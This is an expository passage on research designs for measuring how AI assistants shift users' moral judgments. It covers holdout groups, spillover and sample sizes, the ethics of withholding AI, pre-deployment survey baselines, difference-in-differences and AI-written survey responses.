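A holdout is a group of people who stay away from an AI so that researchers can compare them with its users. Suppose the country with the promise-breaking assistant still has some people who have never consulted it. If they are stricter about promises than users, the gap may show how far the assistant has shifted its users' views. Researchers can also use their answers as reference judgments.

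Researchers could find or create a holdout in four ways.

| Holdout | Who is in it | Comparison group | What a difference could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term abstainers | AI users who accept payment to stop for some weeks | Similar users who carry on | How much current use sways moral judgment |
| Voluntary non-users | People who have decided against AI or have no interest in it | Users of similar age, income and background | Moral views that have become rare among users |
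| Low-access communities | People without the devices, connections or language support to use AI | Similar communities that have access | Assumptions that the AI and its users share |
| Long-term panels | People who accept payment to avoid AI for years | People whom researchers leave free to use it | Changes that build up slowly |

### Paying people to stop

The nearest precedent for paying people to give up AI comes from social media. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, adults who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the American presidential election, and offered the others $25 to deactivate for one week. Because both groups were paid to quit, neither had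 much more reason than the other to drop out or to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

Most people kept to the agreement. Before the experiment, about 90% of participants used the platform on a given day. In the five weeks when only the abstainers had to stay away, 15–20% of them used it on a given day, a reduction of about 83%. Between 9% and 14% of each group did not complete the post-election survey.

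Allcott and colleagues corrected for the abstainers who kept logging in. A simplified version of the correction divides the difference in opinion between the groups by the reduction in use. If abstainers cut their use by 83% and their opinions differ by 0.083 standard deviations, the estimated effect of quitting completely is 0.10 standard deviations.

Leaving either platform for six weeks had no significant effect on how far apart supporters of the two parties stood on political issues, and the results rule out an effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations. An earlier paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), found that leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarization on issues by about 0.10 standard deviations. The later paper suggests that leaving one platform matters less during a presidential campaign,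 when people encounter political information everywhere. The two experiments also covered different issues.

A study of AI would need a different measure of opinion from the 2020 experiment, which scored each opinion by how far it leaned towards the participant's own party. If Facebook had moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, one party's scores would have risen and the other's fallen, and the average might have stayed the same. A similar measure could miss the effect of an assistant that makes everyone more relaxed about promises, so researchers should record each moral judgment directly.

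Finding no difference after six weeks would also be hard to interpret. Suppose years of use have shifted people's answers by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of any shift wears off every four weeks. After six weeks, abstainers will have lost about 65% of the shift, so they will differ from continuing users by 0.13 standard deviations. But if users have adopted the assistant's view of promises as their own, nothing wears off and the groups give the same answers, just as they would if the assistant had never influenced anyone. Short-term abstention therefore measures only the influence that depends on continued use.

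The participants in these experiments were also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users who received an invitation in 2020, only 52,821 (0.5%) agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The final sample was more liberal and more interested in civic life than Facebook users in general, though the researchers partly corrected for this by weighting. Random assignment made the two groups similar to each other, but not to the people who ignored the invitation. A similar experiment with AI would miss anyone who depends on an assistant too much to give it up for $25 a week, and those may be the people it has influenced most.

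### Keeping a control group off AI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deactivated the accounts itself and supplied data on who logged back in. Doing the same for AI would require the cooperation of many companies. Abstainers may also switch to a substitute. People who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps, about a quarter of the time they would have spent on Facebook. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for a study could turn to Gemini, and if the two give similar moral advice, she would differ little from participants who kept using ChatGPT.

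Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies, nearly all randomized trials, of how access to AI affects people's performance. These researchers distinguished spillover, where AI's influence reaches the control group indirectly, from contamination, where members of the control group use AI themselves. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, because people with internet access can easily find a chatbot but can't easily get an experimental drug.

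To deal with cheating, the interviewees proposed monitoring participants' devices, blocking AI sites or lending out restricted laptops. They also proposed an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their payment, and researchers would then exclude their data. These measures work for a task that takes an afternoon, but someone who has to live normally for months will meet AI at work, in her phone's keyboard and at the top of her search results. For a study that long, researchers first have to decide which of these count as AI.

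The AI may also change during the study. One interviewee's team found that, after an update, a model began refusing requests it had previously accepted, and the update had removed the team's access to the earlier version. A trial lasting several months would measure the effect of living with a changing product, and a difference between the groups would be hard to trace to any one model's values.

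Participants also know which group they are in. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that people's expectations of AI would affect their performance. In a study of moral judgment, abstainers might come to see themselves as independent thinkers and answer accordingly. This problem would be smaller if the comparison group also abstained for a week, as in the Facebook experiment.

### People who choose not to use AI

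Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by studying people who already live without chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Non-users are not a random sample of the country, as they tend to be older and have lower incomes. The companion article *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that the share who never use them rises from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those aged 65 and over. Chatbot use also varies with income, from 41% of people with lower incomes to 66% of those with upper incomes, but hardly differs by political party.

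Selection of this kind can look like AI influence. Suppose a country has 1,000 young adults and 1,000 old ones, and 66% of the young and 23% of the old use chatbots, as in America's youngest and oldest age groups. Suppose also that 50% of the young and 70% of the old think a small gain never justifies breaking a promise, and that AI has influenced nobody. Because most users are young and most non-users are old, 55% of users hold the strict view, compared with 64% of non-users. The gap is about 0.18 standard deviations, and a researcher who ignored age would attribute it to AI.

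Comparing users and non-users of the same age removes this error. Researchers can also match people on income, education or anything else they have measured, but they can't easily match them on the moral views that led some to avoid AI. A woman who believes that people should work out their own obligations may refuse to ask a chatbot and also take promises very seriously. Her strictness would then explain why she avoids AI, and the assistant would have had no effect on it. Selection can also hide an assistant's influence if the people who avoid AI were more relaxed about promises from the start.

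It is unclear how religion would skew the group of non-users. Some congregations may discourage AI, but Zheng and colleagues found that more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. Non-users are also not the people most worried about AI. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots most, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users for their reasons, and 60% cited lack of interest as a major one, 54% cited worries about personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. A group of mostly uninterested people probably has more ordinary moral views than a group of principled objectors, and would make a better holdout.

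The pool of people who don't use AI chatbots is shrinking. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and from 4% to 19% among those aged 65 and over. The question's wording changed in 2026, so the most recent increase is less certain. Of those who don't use any chatbot, 21% say they are at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If they all did, non-users would fall from 51% to about 40% of adults, and those who remained would be a more unusual group.

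Many adults who don't use chatbots still read AI-written text. Six in ten adults say they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Even if every chatbot user is among those readers, the remaining readers make up 11% of adults, or more than a fifth of those who don't use chatbots.

People who choose not to use AI are most useful for suggesting what to test. Suppose non-users of every age and income object to the assistant's advice about promises, and many give a reason that users rarely mention. The difference could still be due to the kind of people who avoid AI, but researchers can now test how the assistant handles that reason.

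### Communities with little access

Most people still do not use generative AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that 16.3% of working-age people used it in the second half of 2025, with 24.7% in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts the figure for the Global North at 27.5% and reports that the gap has widened.

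These estimates are rough. Microsoft puts American use at 31.3%, far below the 49% in Pew's survey. Part of the reason may be that Microsoft estimates how many people used a product in a given period, while Pew asked whether people ever use one. Microsoft also relies on data from its own systems, which cover some countries poorly. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries where it has too little data, including many in Sub-Saharan Africa. The figures are therefore least reliable in some of the places where researchers would look for a holdout population with little access to AI.

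Such a community could expose an assumption that the AI shares with nearly everyone who uses it. For example, people in a village might regard a promise as a debt of the whole family, which the children must honour if a parent dies. An assistant that treats promises as a private matter between two people would never raise this idea, and its users might not notice the omission. The villagers' disagreement would give the researcher a moral view that the assistant had no part in forming, though it would not prove the assistant wrong.

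Learning from the village how far the assistant has influenced its users would be much harder, because the villagers differ from those users in language, schooling, work and wealth, any of which could explain a difference in moral views. A better comparison is with a similar village that happened to get access earlier, perhaps because a company built a mobile mast nearby. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in stages, and that academics could use the delay as an experiment. If the order depends on technical capacity rather than on who wants the product, the places still waiting are a fair comparison group. But the comparison ends when the product reaches them, which may be before moral views have had time to change.

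The researchers can also introduce AI influence themselves. If they use an AI to translate the questions or summarize the villagers' answers, its way of framing promises may enter the data even though no villager has ever used it.

### Panels that abstain for years

To study slow changes, researchers could pay a panel to avoid AI for five years and compare it with a group free to use AI. Random assignment would prevent selection bias at the start. Researchers could also ask the panel about each new model, which they can't do with a survey taken before an AI's release.

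Recruiting people who have never used AI produces a weak comparison. If only the 21% of non-users who say they may start within a year did so, the groups would differ by about a fifth of the AI's effect. The contrast would be clearer with people who are about to start, such as students entering a university that provides an assistant. It would also be clearer with current users, although their earlier exposure would remain.

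At the $25 a week that Facebook users accepted, each member would cost $6,500 over five years. Payments would probably have to rise over that time, because AI may become much harder to do without. If 10% of members also left each year, only 59% would remain after five years, so a study that needed 392 people per group at the end would have to start with about 660. People whose employers require AI would be among the first to leave. The panel would gradually be reduced to people whose jobs and social circles make little use of AI, which would reintroduce selection bias.

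### Spillover and the size of the study

Someone who never uses AI still talks to people who do. Her doctor, her priest and her favourite columnist may have formed their views with its help. This indirect influence makes people who don't use AI more like those who do, so comparing the two groups understates how much AI has changed people.

Two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) support the first step in this process. In one, participants answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to write either empathically or formally. When they later talked to a human interviewer, their speech carried traces of the AI's language. In the other, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant, and the assistant affected what they paid attention to and how they understood the task. Participants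 didn't have to trust the AI for this to happen. But the speakers had all used or heard an AI, and neither experiment concerned moral views. The experiments therefore don't show whether a listener who has never used AI would adopt its view of promises.

The effect on a study's size is easy to calculate. Suppose AI use moves the average moral judgment by *d* standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many people in each group:

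*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a shift of 0.2 requires 392 people per group. If half of the effect also reaches the holdout, the observable difference falls to 0.1, and researchers need four times as many people.

| Share of the effect that reaches the holdout | Observable difference | People needed per group |
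|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 392 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 697 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 1,568 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 9,800 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assistant has moved everyone in the country by the same amount, so the comparison can't detect the change, however many people take part.

Studies of AI assistance are usually much smaller than this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, the true shift would have to be about 0.53 standard deviations for a study to have the same chance of detecting it. If abstainers cut their AI use by only 83% and the effect shrinks in proportion, the required sample rises from 392 people per group to about 570.

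Researchers also can't determine how much spillover there is by enlarging the sample. An observed difference of 0.1 could mean that the assistant moved users by 0.1 and the holdout not at all, or that it moved users by 0.2 and the holdout by 0.1. Allcott and colleagues similarly warn that their experiment measures what happens when individuals leave Facebook, and that closing Facebook for everyone could have wider effects, for example on what news outlets cover.

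Researchers can look for spillover by varying how much contact the holdout has with users. They could pay one person in ten to abstain from using the assistant in some towns and nine in ten in others. If abstainers surrounded by users are closer to the assistant's view than abstainers surrounded by abstainers, the assistant is influencing them through their neighbours. This design still misses any influence that reaches every town equally, such as through national television.

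Researchers could also have whole towns abstain from AI, which would cut off most local spillover. But people in the same town tend to think alike, so each adds less information. If researchers survey 50 people per town and the correlation between answers within a town is 0.05, they need about 1,350 people per group, spread over 27 towns. That is slightly fewer people than they would need if spillover halved the effect, but persuading 27 towns to give up AI would be far harder than recruiting extra individuals to make up for spillover.

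Spillover does less damage when researchers use the holdout only for reference judgments. In the copying model, if users repeat the assistant's answer half the time, 35% of them reject one of its mistakes. If people in the holdout pick up the answer from others and repeat it a quarter of the time, 52.5% of them reject the mistake, a majority even though half of the assistant's effect has reached them. That majority is small and disappears once the holdout's copying rate passes 29%. Below that rate, researchers can still learn something from a partly exposed holdout, even when it is too small or too exposed to measure how much the assistant has changed its users' judgments.

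### What a holdout does not know

People who avoid AI can judge independently of it, but they also miss some of what they need to know to judge situations that involve it. Suppose a man has an AI assistant write his apology to a neighbour for a broken promise, and the neighbour finds out. Someone who has never used an assistant may condemn the man because she assumes he made no effort, when he spent an hour correcting the draft. Or she may not understand why the neighbour, who has received five such apologies that month, is bothered.

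In the Facebook experiment, people who left the platform became slightly worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, or a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They may also have become better at rejecting false stories that were circulating online, although this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Staying away from AI could similarly protect people from its errors while leaving them less aware of what it has changed.

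Researchers can give the holdout group the missing facts before asking for a judgment. They would have to write the briefing without AI and keep moral framing out of it, which is difficult when the facts concern what AI does to people. They could also have AI users and the holdout group question each other about their experience, but this would expose the holdout group to AI's influence, so they could do it only at the end of a study.

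People kept apart from AI need no briefing to judge old questions, such as whether to keep a promise to drive a neighbour to hospital. On questions about AI companions or automated apologies, their first reactions deserve less weight than their reasons. If a non-user objects because she has misunderstood how people use the technology, the researcher can correct her and ask again. Her objection is better evidence if she still holds it after the correction.

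### The ethics of withholding AI

Paying adults to leave Facebook for six weeks raised few ethical difficulties. Participants gave informed consent and could log back in at any time, though doing so meant losing the payment. Allcott and colleagues judged the possible harms no greater than those of ordinary life, and an independent ethics board approved the project.

That judgment would be harder to defend for five years without AI. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for work, and 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. A panel member might lose a promotion, or miss medical information that would have sent her to a doctor sooner. When she joins, she also can't know what AI will be able to do in the fourth year. Researchers should therefore ask for consent again at regular intervals and pay for each week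 completed, so that nobody stays only to collect a large sum at the end. Making it easy to leave will increase dropout, which the study has to accept.

If panel members are paid to avoid AI, an unemployed man may need the money too much to refuse an offer that a well-paid lawyer would ignore, even if AI would have helped him find work. Poorer people would then bear the burden of checking an AI's values, while everyone who uses the AI would share the benefit.

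A narrower promise not to discuss personal or moral matters with an AI would do members less harm, because they could still use it for work and health. But in the autocomplete experiments, a slanted writing tool changed people's opinions even though they hadn't asked it for advice. This version would therefore protect members' interests while making their judgment somewhat less independent.

Children would make an especially informative holdout, because researchers could see how moral views develop without AI. They are also the hardest group to justify including, because a child can't give informed consent to growing up without a technology her classmates use, and she can't have those years again if it turns out badly. The Facebook experiment admitted only adults. Researchers can still survey children whose parents have already decided against AI, if both parents and children agree. Researchers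 would not be withholding anything from these children, although the sample will be far from representative.

Communities that lack access to AI raise a different concern. They usually didn't choose to go without it, and the reason is often poverty. Once researchers or AI companies depend on a village as an independent check, they have a reason to prefer that it stay unconnected. The villagers would then be used to improve a product they can't use. To avoid this, researchers should have no say in whether or when access arrives, and should plan from the start to lose the village as a check when it does. They can also ask the villagers what they want from an AI that may soon reach them, and pass those answers to the company along with the villagers' views on promises.

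## Measurements taken before an AI is deployed

A pre-deployment baseline is a measurement of people's moral views taken before a given AI was in wide use, such as a survey from the year before the promise-breaking assistant came out. The spread of AI makes a holdout less independent over time, but it can't influence survey answers people have already given.

Researchers can compare the assistant's answers directly with those the public gave before it was deployed. They can also ask the public the same questions again and look for changes the assistant may have caused. This second comparison is much harder, because people's views change for many reasons and the surveys that measure them also change.

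### Existing baselines

Researchers built the main baselines to study social change, politics or moral psychology, not to check an AI.

| Baseline | Date | Size | What people answered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 2017–2022, with some later interviews | 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories | How justifiable acts such as tax cheating, abortion and euthanasia are | Reasons, and everyday duties such as keeping promises |
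| General Social Survey | Since 1972 | Roughly 1,400 to 4,500 Americans per round | Whether acts such as extramarital sex are wrong, and when abortion or suicide is acceptable | Other countries, and most dilemmas |
| Moral Machine | Online from 2016, results in 2018 | About 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories | Whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash | Nearly all other moral questions |
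| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Main validation study in 2011 | More than 30,000 volunteers | How much concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty matter | What to do when these concerns conflict |
| America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll | September 2019 | More than 500 American voters | Policies on topics such as immigration and health care, before and after discussion | Personal morality |

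The World Values Survey has the widest reach. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the survey has had over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981. Wave 7 and the closely related European Values Study together have 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. For wave 7, the World Values Survey aimed for the equivalent of a simple random sample of 1,200 people in every country except the smallest, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

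In one survey, respondents rate acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Two people may each give tax cheating a 2, one because it breaks the law and the other because it leaves less money for hospitals. An AI assistant could match the average rating while ignoring one of those reasons.

The moral psychology datasets have a similar gap. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what people value from how they apply a principle to a case. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both care a great deal about harm, but the utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire would give them the same score for harm. The Moral Machine does record verdicts on cases, but the cases are all car crashes and the verdicts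 come only from people who chose to play an online game.

Even a narrow dataset can expose a difference between people and an AI. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers with existing human answers to 14 choices between two patients who need the same kidney. When the patients differed only in how many people depended on them, most humans favoured the one with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, favoured the one with fewer. Across the 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' answers. These percentages should be compared with some caution, because asking one model the same question 60 times doesn't sample opinion the way asking 60 people does.

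Deliberative Polls record people's views before and after discussion, so a researcher can compare an AI's answers with people's considered opinions as well as their first reactions.

### Which date counts as "before"

For chatbots in general, the natural dividing line is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey falls mostly before it, but according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the final update, in April 2024, included data for India from 2023. Researchers should therefore sort the answers by interview date rather than by wave.

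Answers from 2023 still have some value. In the United States, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by then. Even if those users had copied its answers on half of all moral questions, the copying rate for the whole public would have been 9%, well below the 29% at which, in the copying model, the majority begins to endorse the AI's mistakes.

When the question concerns a particular model, the baseline can be measured after earlier versions were released. Suppose a 2026 update makes the assistant more lenient about broken promises. A 2025 survey is a good baseline for that change, even though many respondents had used earlier versions. It doesn't work well for mistakes the update inherited from those versions, because users may already have learned them.

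Even earlier measurements may be better, because algorithms on Facebook and YouTube were affecting which moral arguments people came across long before 2022. Many of the posts they promoted later became training text for chatbots. If a feed full of angry stories taught a woman in 2019 that promise-breakers deserve public shaming, and a chatbot learned the same lesson from the same stories, their agreement would not be independent, even if she had never used a chatbot. A survey from 2000 would avoid this problem, but people in 2000 also differed from people today in many ways unrelated to AI.

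The best survey date depends on the purpose. A researcher can start with the latest survey that predates the suspected influence, then check whether an older one gives the same result. If the assistant disagrees with people in 2019 but not with people in 2000, the cause may be something that changed between those years.

There are fewer options for the "after" measurement. The World Values Survey launched its eighth wave in January 2024, and *WVS World Values Survey*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, gives 2024–2026 as the planned period. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that interviews for its next round began in the first country in December 2025. So in some countries, the nearest measurements before and after deployment could be as much as nine years apart, with a pandemic in between.

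### Separating AI influence from other change

Moral views can change greatly without the influence of chatbots. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex is always wrong fell from roughly three quarters in 1990 to about a third in 2018. If a similar change had begun in 2022, people could easily have attributed it to AI.

Difference-in-differences, a standard way to allow for such trends, measures how much more users changed than a comparison group did. It works best when the survey returns to the same people. Nobody interviewed in 2020 was yet a heavy user of chatbots, and if each survey draws a new sample, researchers cannot tell which of the 2020 respondents later became one. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey includes a panel that is interviewed repeatedly. According to Boukes's project page, *World Value Survey*,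 it allows comparisons of the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

Suppose researchers had asked a panel on those dates whether a small gain can justify breaking a promise. The figures below are invented and give the percentage who said yes.

| Group, by AI use in 2026 | 2012 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 22 | 30 | 40 |
| Light users | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Gap | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Between 2020 and 2026, heavy users moved by 10 points and light users by 4. The simple difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is 6 points, assuming the two groups would have moved by the same amount without AI (the parallel trends assumption).

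The earlier figures count against that assumption. The gap had already widened by 4 points in the eight years before 2020, when neither group had a chatbot. At that rate it would have widened by another 3 points in six years anyway. Subtracting them gives

(10 − 4) − 3 = 3

so 3 points are left for the assistant to explain. It has several rivals:

- The earlier trend may have sped up on its own. Heavy users may be younger or more likely to live in cities, where views were already changing faster.
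- Something else may have affected the groups differently after 2020. If heavy users mostly have office jobs, the pandemic sent more of them home to work, which could have changed how they think about obligations to other people.
- People who were already becoming more relaxed about promises may have liked the assistant's advice and used it more. Their changing views would then have caused their heavy use.
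- The people who dropped out of the panel may have differed between the groups.
- Some heavy users may have asked an AI to complete the survey. If their true figure in 2026 was 37% and the AI always says yes, it would need to write only about 5% of their answers to raise the figure to 40%.

The 3 points could also be too low, because the assistant may have caused part of the light users' own 4-point change.

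A further test is to repeat the calculation for moral questions on which the assistant takes no side. If the gap on those questions also widened by 3 points more than expected, the assistant's advice is probably not the reason. If the gap widened only on questions where the assistant favours one answer, its advice is more likely to be the reason.

With 500 new people per group each year, the estimate of 3 points would also have a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be compatible with no effect. Researchers would need about 16,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size. Interviewing the same people each time would halve that number to about 8,000 per group if their answers in different years had a correlation of 0.5, but the World Values Survey interviews far fewer people than that in most countries.

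### When the same question gets a different answer

A comparison over time is also valid only if the question means the same thing in both years. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that words such as "bullying" and "trauma" had come to cover milder cases than before. The meaning of "promise" could broaden in the same way. If people start to count tapping "going" on an online invitation as a promise, more of them will say that a promise may be broken for a small gain, even if they object as strongly as ever to breaking a promise to drive someone to the hospital. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by describing a specific case or by asking respondents which of several cases involve a promise.

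The way people take a survey can matter as much as its wording. The General Social Survey relied mainly on interviews in people's homes until the pandemic, when it moved mostly online for its 2021 round. People may admit more online than to an interviewer, so some of the change in answers between 2018 and 2021 may not reflect a change in views. The switch came just before the date on which a study of chatbots would depend.

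People also answer the same moral question differently on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two kidney patients should get a transplant. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma.

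Answers were less stable when the choice involved more trade-offs and when people took more details into account. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over time and rely more on what mattered most to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each detail. Keswani and colleagues point out that this simplification could reflect clearer thinking or tiredness, and that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients, and their views might change more over years.

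This instability can look like AI influence. If each person randomly departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, 18% of people will give different answers in two surveys even though nobody has changed their mind. If each person does so 20% of the time, 32% will. A researcher who counted the people whose answers had changed since the baseline would therefore find many, even in a country without AI.

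Averages are safer, but random departures from people's usual answers still make real changes look smaller. When people depart from their usual answer 10% of the time, a true shift of 10 points appears as 8, and at 20% it appears as 6. A change in consistency can also look like a change in opinion. Suppose 80% of people usually say the man must keep his promise. If people depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, 68% will say so in a survey. If an assistant that always gives the same advice reduces that rate to 10%, the figure will rise to 74%. The public would seem to have become stricter, even though people's usual answers had not changed.

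Some minority answers in a baseline may also be noise of this kind. In Dickerson and colleagues' human data, 17% of answers went against the majority, and some of these could have come from people who would have joined the majority on another day. To estimate how many, researchers have to ask at least some questions twice in the same survey.

### Survey answers written by AI

AI now writes some of the answers that researchers collect online. This doesn't affect old baselines, but it moves later measurements towards the AI's view, just as they would move if AI had really influenced people's moral judgments.

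Estimates of how many online study participants use AI to answer vary widely because they count different things. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on the research platform Prolific, in which around two thirds said they had never used AI to answer open-ended questions. Asher, Gold and colleagues recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025 for *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026). About 9% of the 928 participants submitted text they could not have typed themselves. In simulations, this much undetected outside help made effects look 10% smaller and increased the sample a study needs by up to 30%.

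The broadest evidence suggests that AI help is much rarer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the users had used it for at least one submission, the top 5% made 64% of the assisted submissions.

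Of the assisted submissions, 55% included AI help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference. People who used ChatGPT more each day were also more likely to use it in a study, which supports the worry that, in a before-and-after comparison, heavy users' answers are less their own. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because most of the 408 also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues could not observe. It could be lower on Prolific as a whole, since not everyone there uses ChatGPT weekly.

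Prolific is one of the better online platforms for avoiding responses from AI agents, which are programs that complete a whole survey on someone's behalf. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for these agents using five tests that people rarely fail but agents often fail, such as whether the typing has a human rhythm. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On the seven online platforms, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits from Mechanical Turk. Not all of those who failed were agents, because a person who pastes in text can fail too.

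The suspect answers changed the results of a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who answered in person. Without the suspect answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

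However, deleting suspect answers can bias the sample. Someone who lets an AI fill in a survey may sincerely think this is fine, and may also rely on AI for much else. Removing her makes the sample stricter about this than the public and leaves out one of the people AI has probably influenced most.

Suppose 60% of people object to breaking the promise, the same share as in the baseline, and no AI-written answer contains an objection. If AI writes 1% of the answers, the survey will show 59.4% objecting, a negligible error. The figure falls to 54.6% if AI writes 9% of the answers and to 35.4% if it writes 41%, so public opinion would seem to have changed even though it hadn't.

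Researchers disagree about how much AI respondents threaten online surveys. Westwood built one that passed nearly all standard attention checks and kept its answers consistent with an invented personal background (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that passing a test survey does not show that such agents can hold accounts on a real panel and go unnoticed for long. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the results from Prolific so far support their objection. Other researchers, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, are more concerned about people who answer carelessly.

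Surveys that anyone can join through a link are more vulnerable to AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes one from September 2025 that collected 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Westwood thinks samples drawn from lists of home addresses are probably immune to this kind of attack, because the researchers choose the respondents. The next British wave of the World Values Survey will also use random sampling, so it should be better protected than a volunteer panel. A randomly chosen respondent can still ask a chatbot what to say, which is a reason to keep some interviews face to face.

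### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

The same idea works on a much smaller scale if a person writes down her own answer to a question before she sees the AI's. This takes a minute instead of years, and each answer is a baseline for one person on one question.

If she then sees the AI's answer and may revise her own, a researcher can measure how far it moved her. Psychologists who study advice call this the weight of advice:

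(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose she rates the man's duty to keep his promise at 80 out of 100, the assistant rates it at 40, and she settles on 60. The weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the assistant's rating. If her first rating is the same as the assistant's, the weight is undefined, but her agreement is more useful as a check because she reached it before seeing the assistant's answer. The measured weight may be lower than in everyday life, because people tend to stick to an answer they have written down, and most users ask the assistant without first writing down their own.

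Recording a person's answer before she sees the assistant's reply keeps that reply from influencing her, but it doesn't remove the influence of earlier advice that she now takes for her own view. In the copying model, suppose a respondent has already absorbed the assistant's answer on 20% of questions, and on the rest she copies it 30% of the time when she can see it. Her total copying rate is 44% if the answer is visible and 20% if she answers first. Answering first therefore raises the share of the assistant's mistakes she catches from 39% to 56%, and a majority of people like her would reject a mistake. But if she has absorbed the assistant's answer on 35% of questions after several more years, she would catch only about 46% of its mistakes even when she answers first, and the majority would endorse them.

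This method is therefore most useful for new questions and for people with little previous exposure. It also requires questions written without AI.

### What to collect now

A survey of moral judgments taken today can provide a baseline for future AI systems, though not for ChatGPT, which people already use. Because many respondents already use chatbots, the survey should record which ones they use, since when, how often and for what. Later researchers could then pick out people with little exposure, or compare heavy and light users from a known starting point. These details will be hard to reconstruct in 2030 because people forget how they used a product five years earlier.

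The survey should ask people for their verdicts, their reasons, and the best argument on the other side. It should cover both general values and specific cases, and vary the cases slightly to find out which details matter to people. In a case about a promise to take a neighbour to hospital, researchers might vary the size of the gain from breaking the promise, who made it, and whether the neighbour has another way to get there. Open answers are the easiest for respondents to produce with AI, so interviewers should collect at least some of them in person. For online answers, researchers can keep the raw typing data so that others can apply better tests for AI use later. Asking people not to use AI may help, but Xu and Malkin found that measures that reduced AI use did not necessarily improve the quality of the data.

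Some respondents should answer the same questions again after two weeks, so that researchers know how much answers vary when nothing has happened to change them. All respondents should agree to be interviewed again in later years. Comparing them with a new sample in each of those years would help show whether the people who stay in the panel have become unusual.

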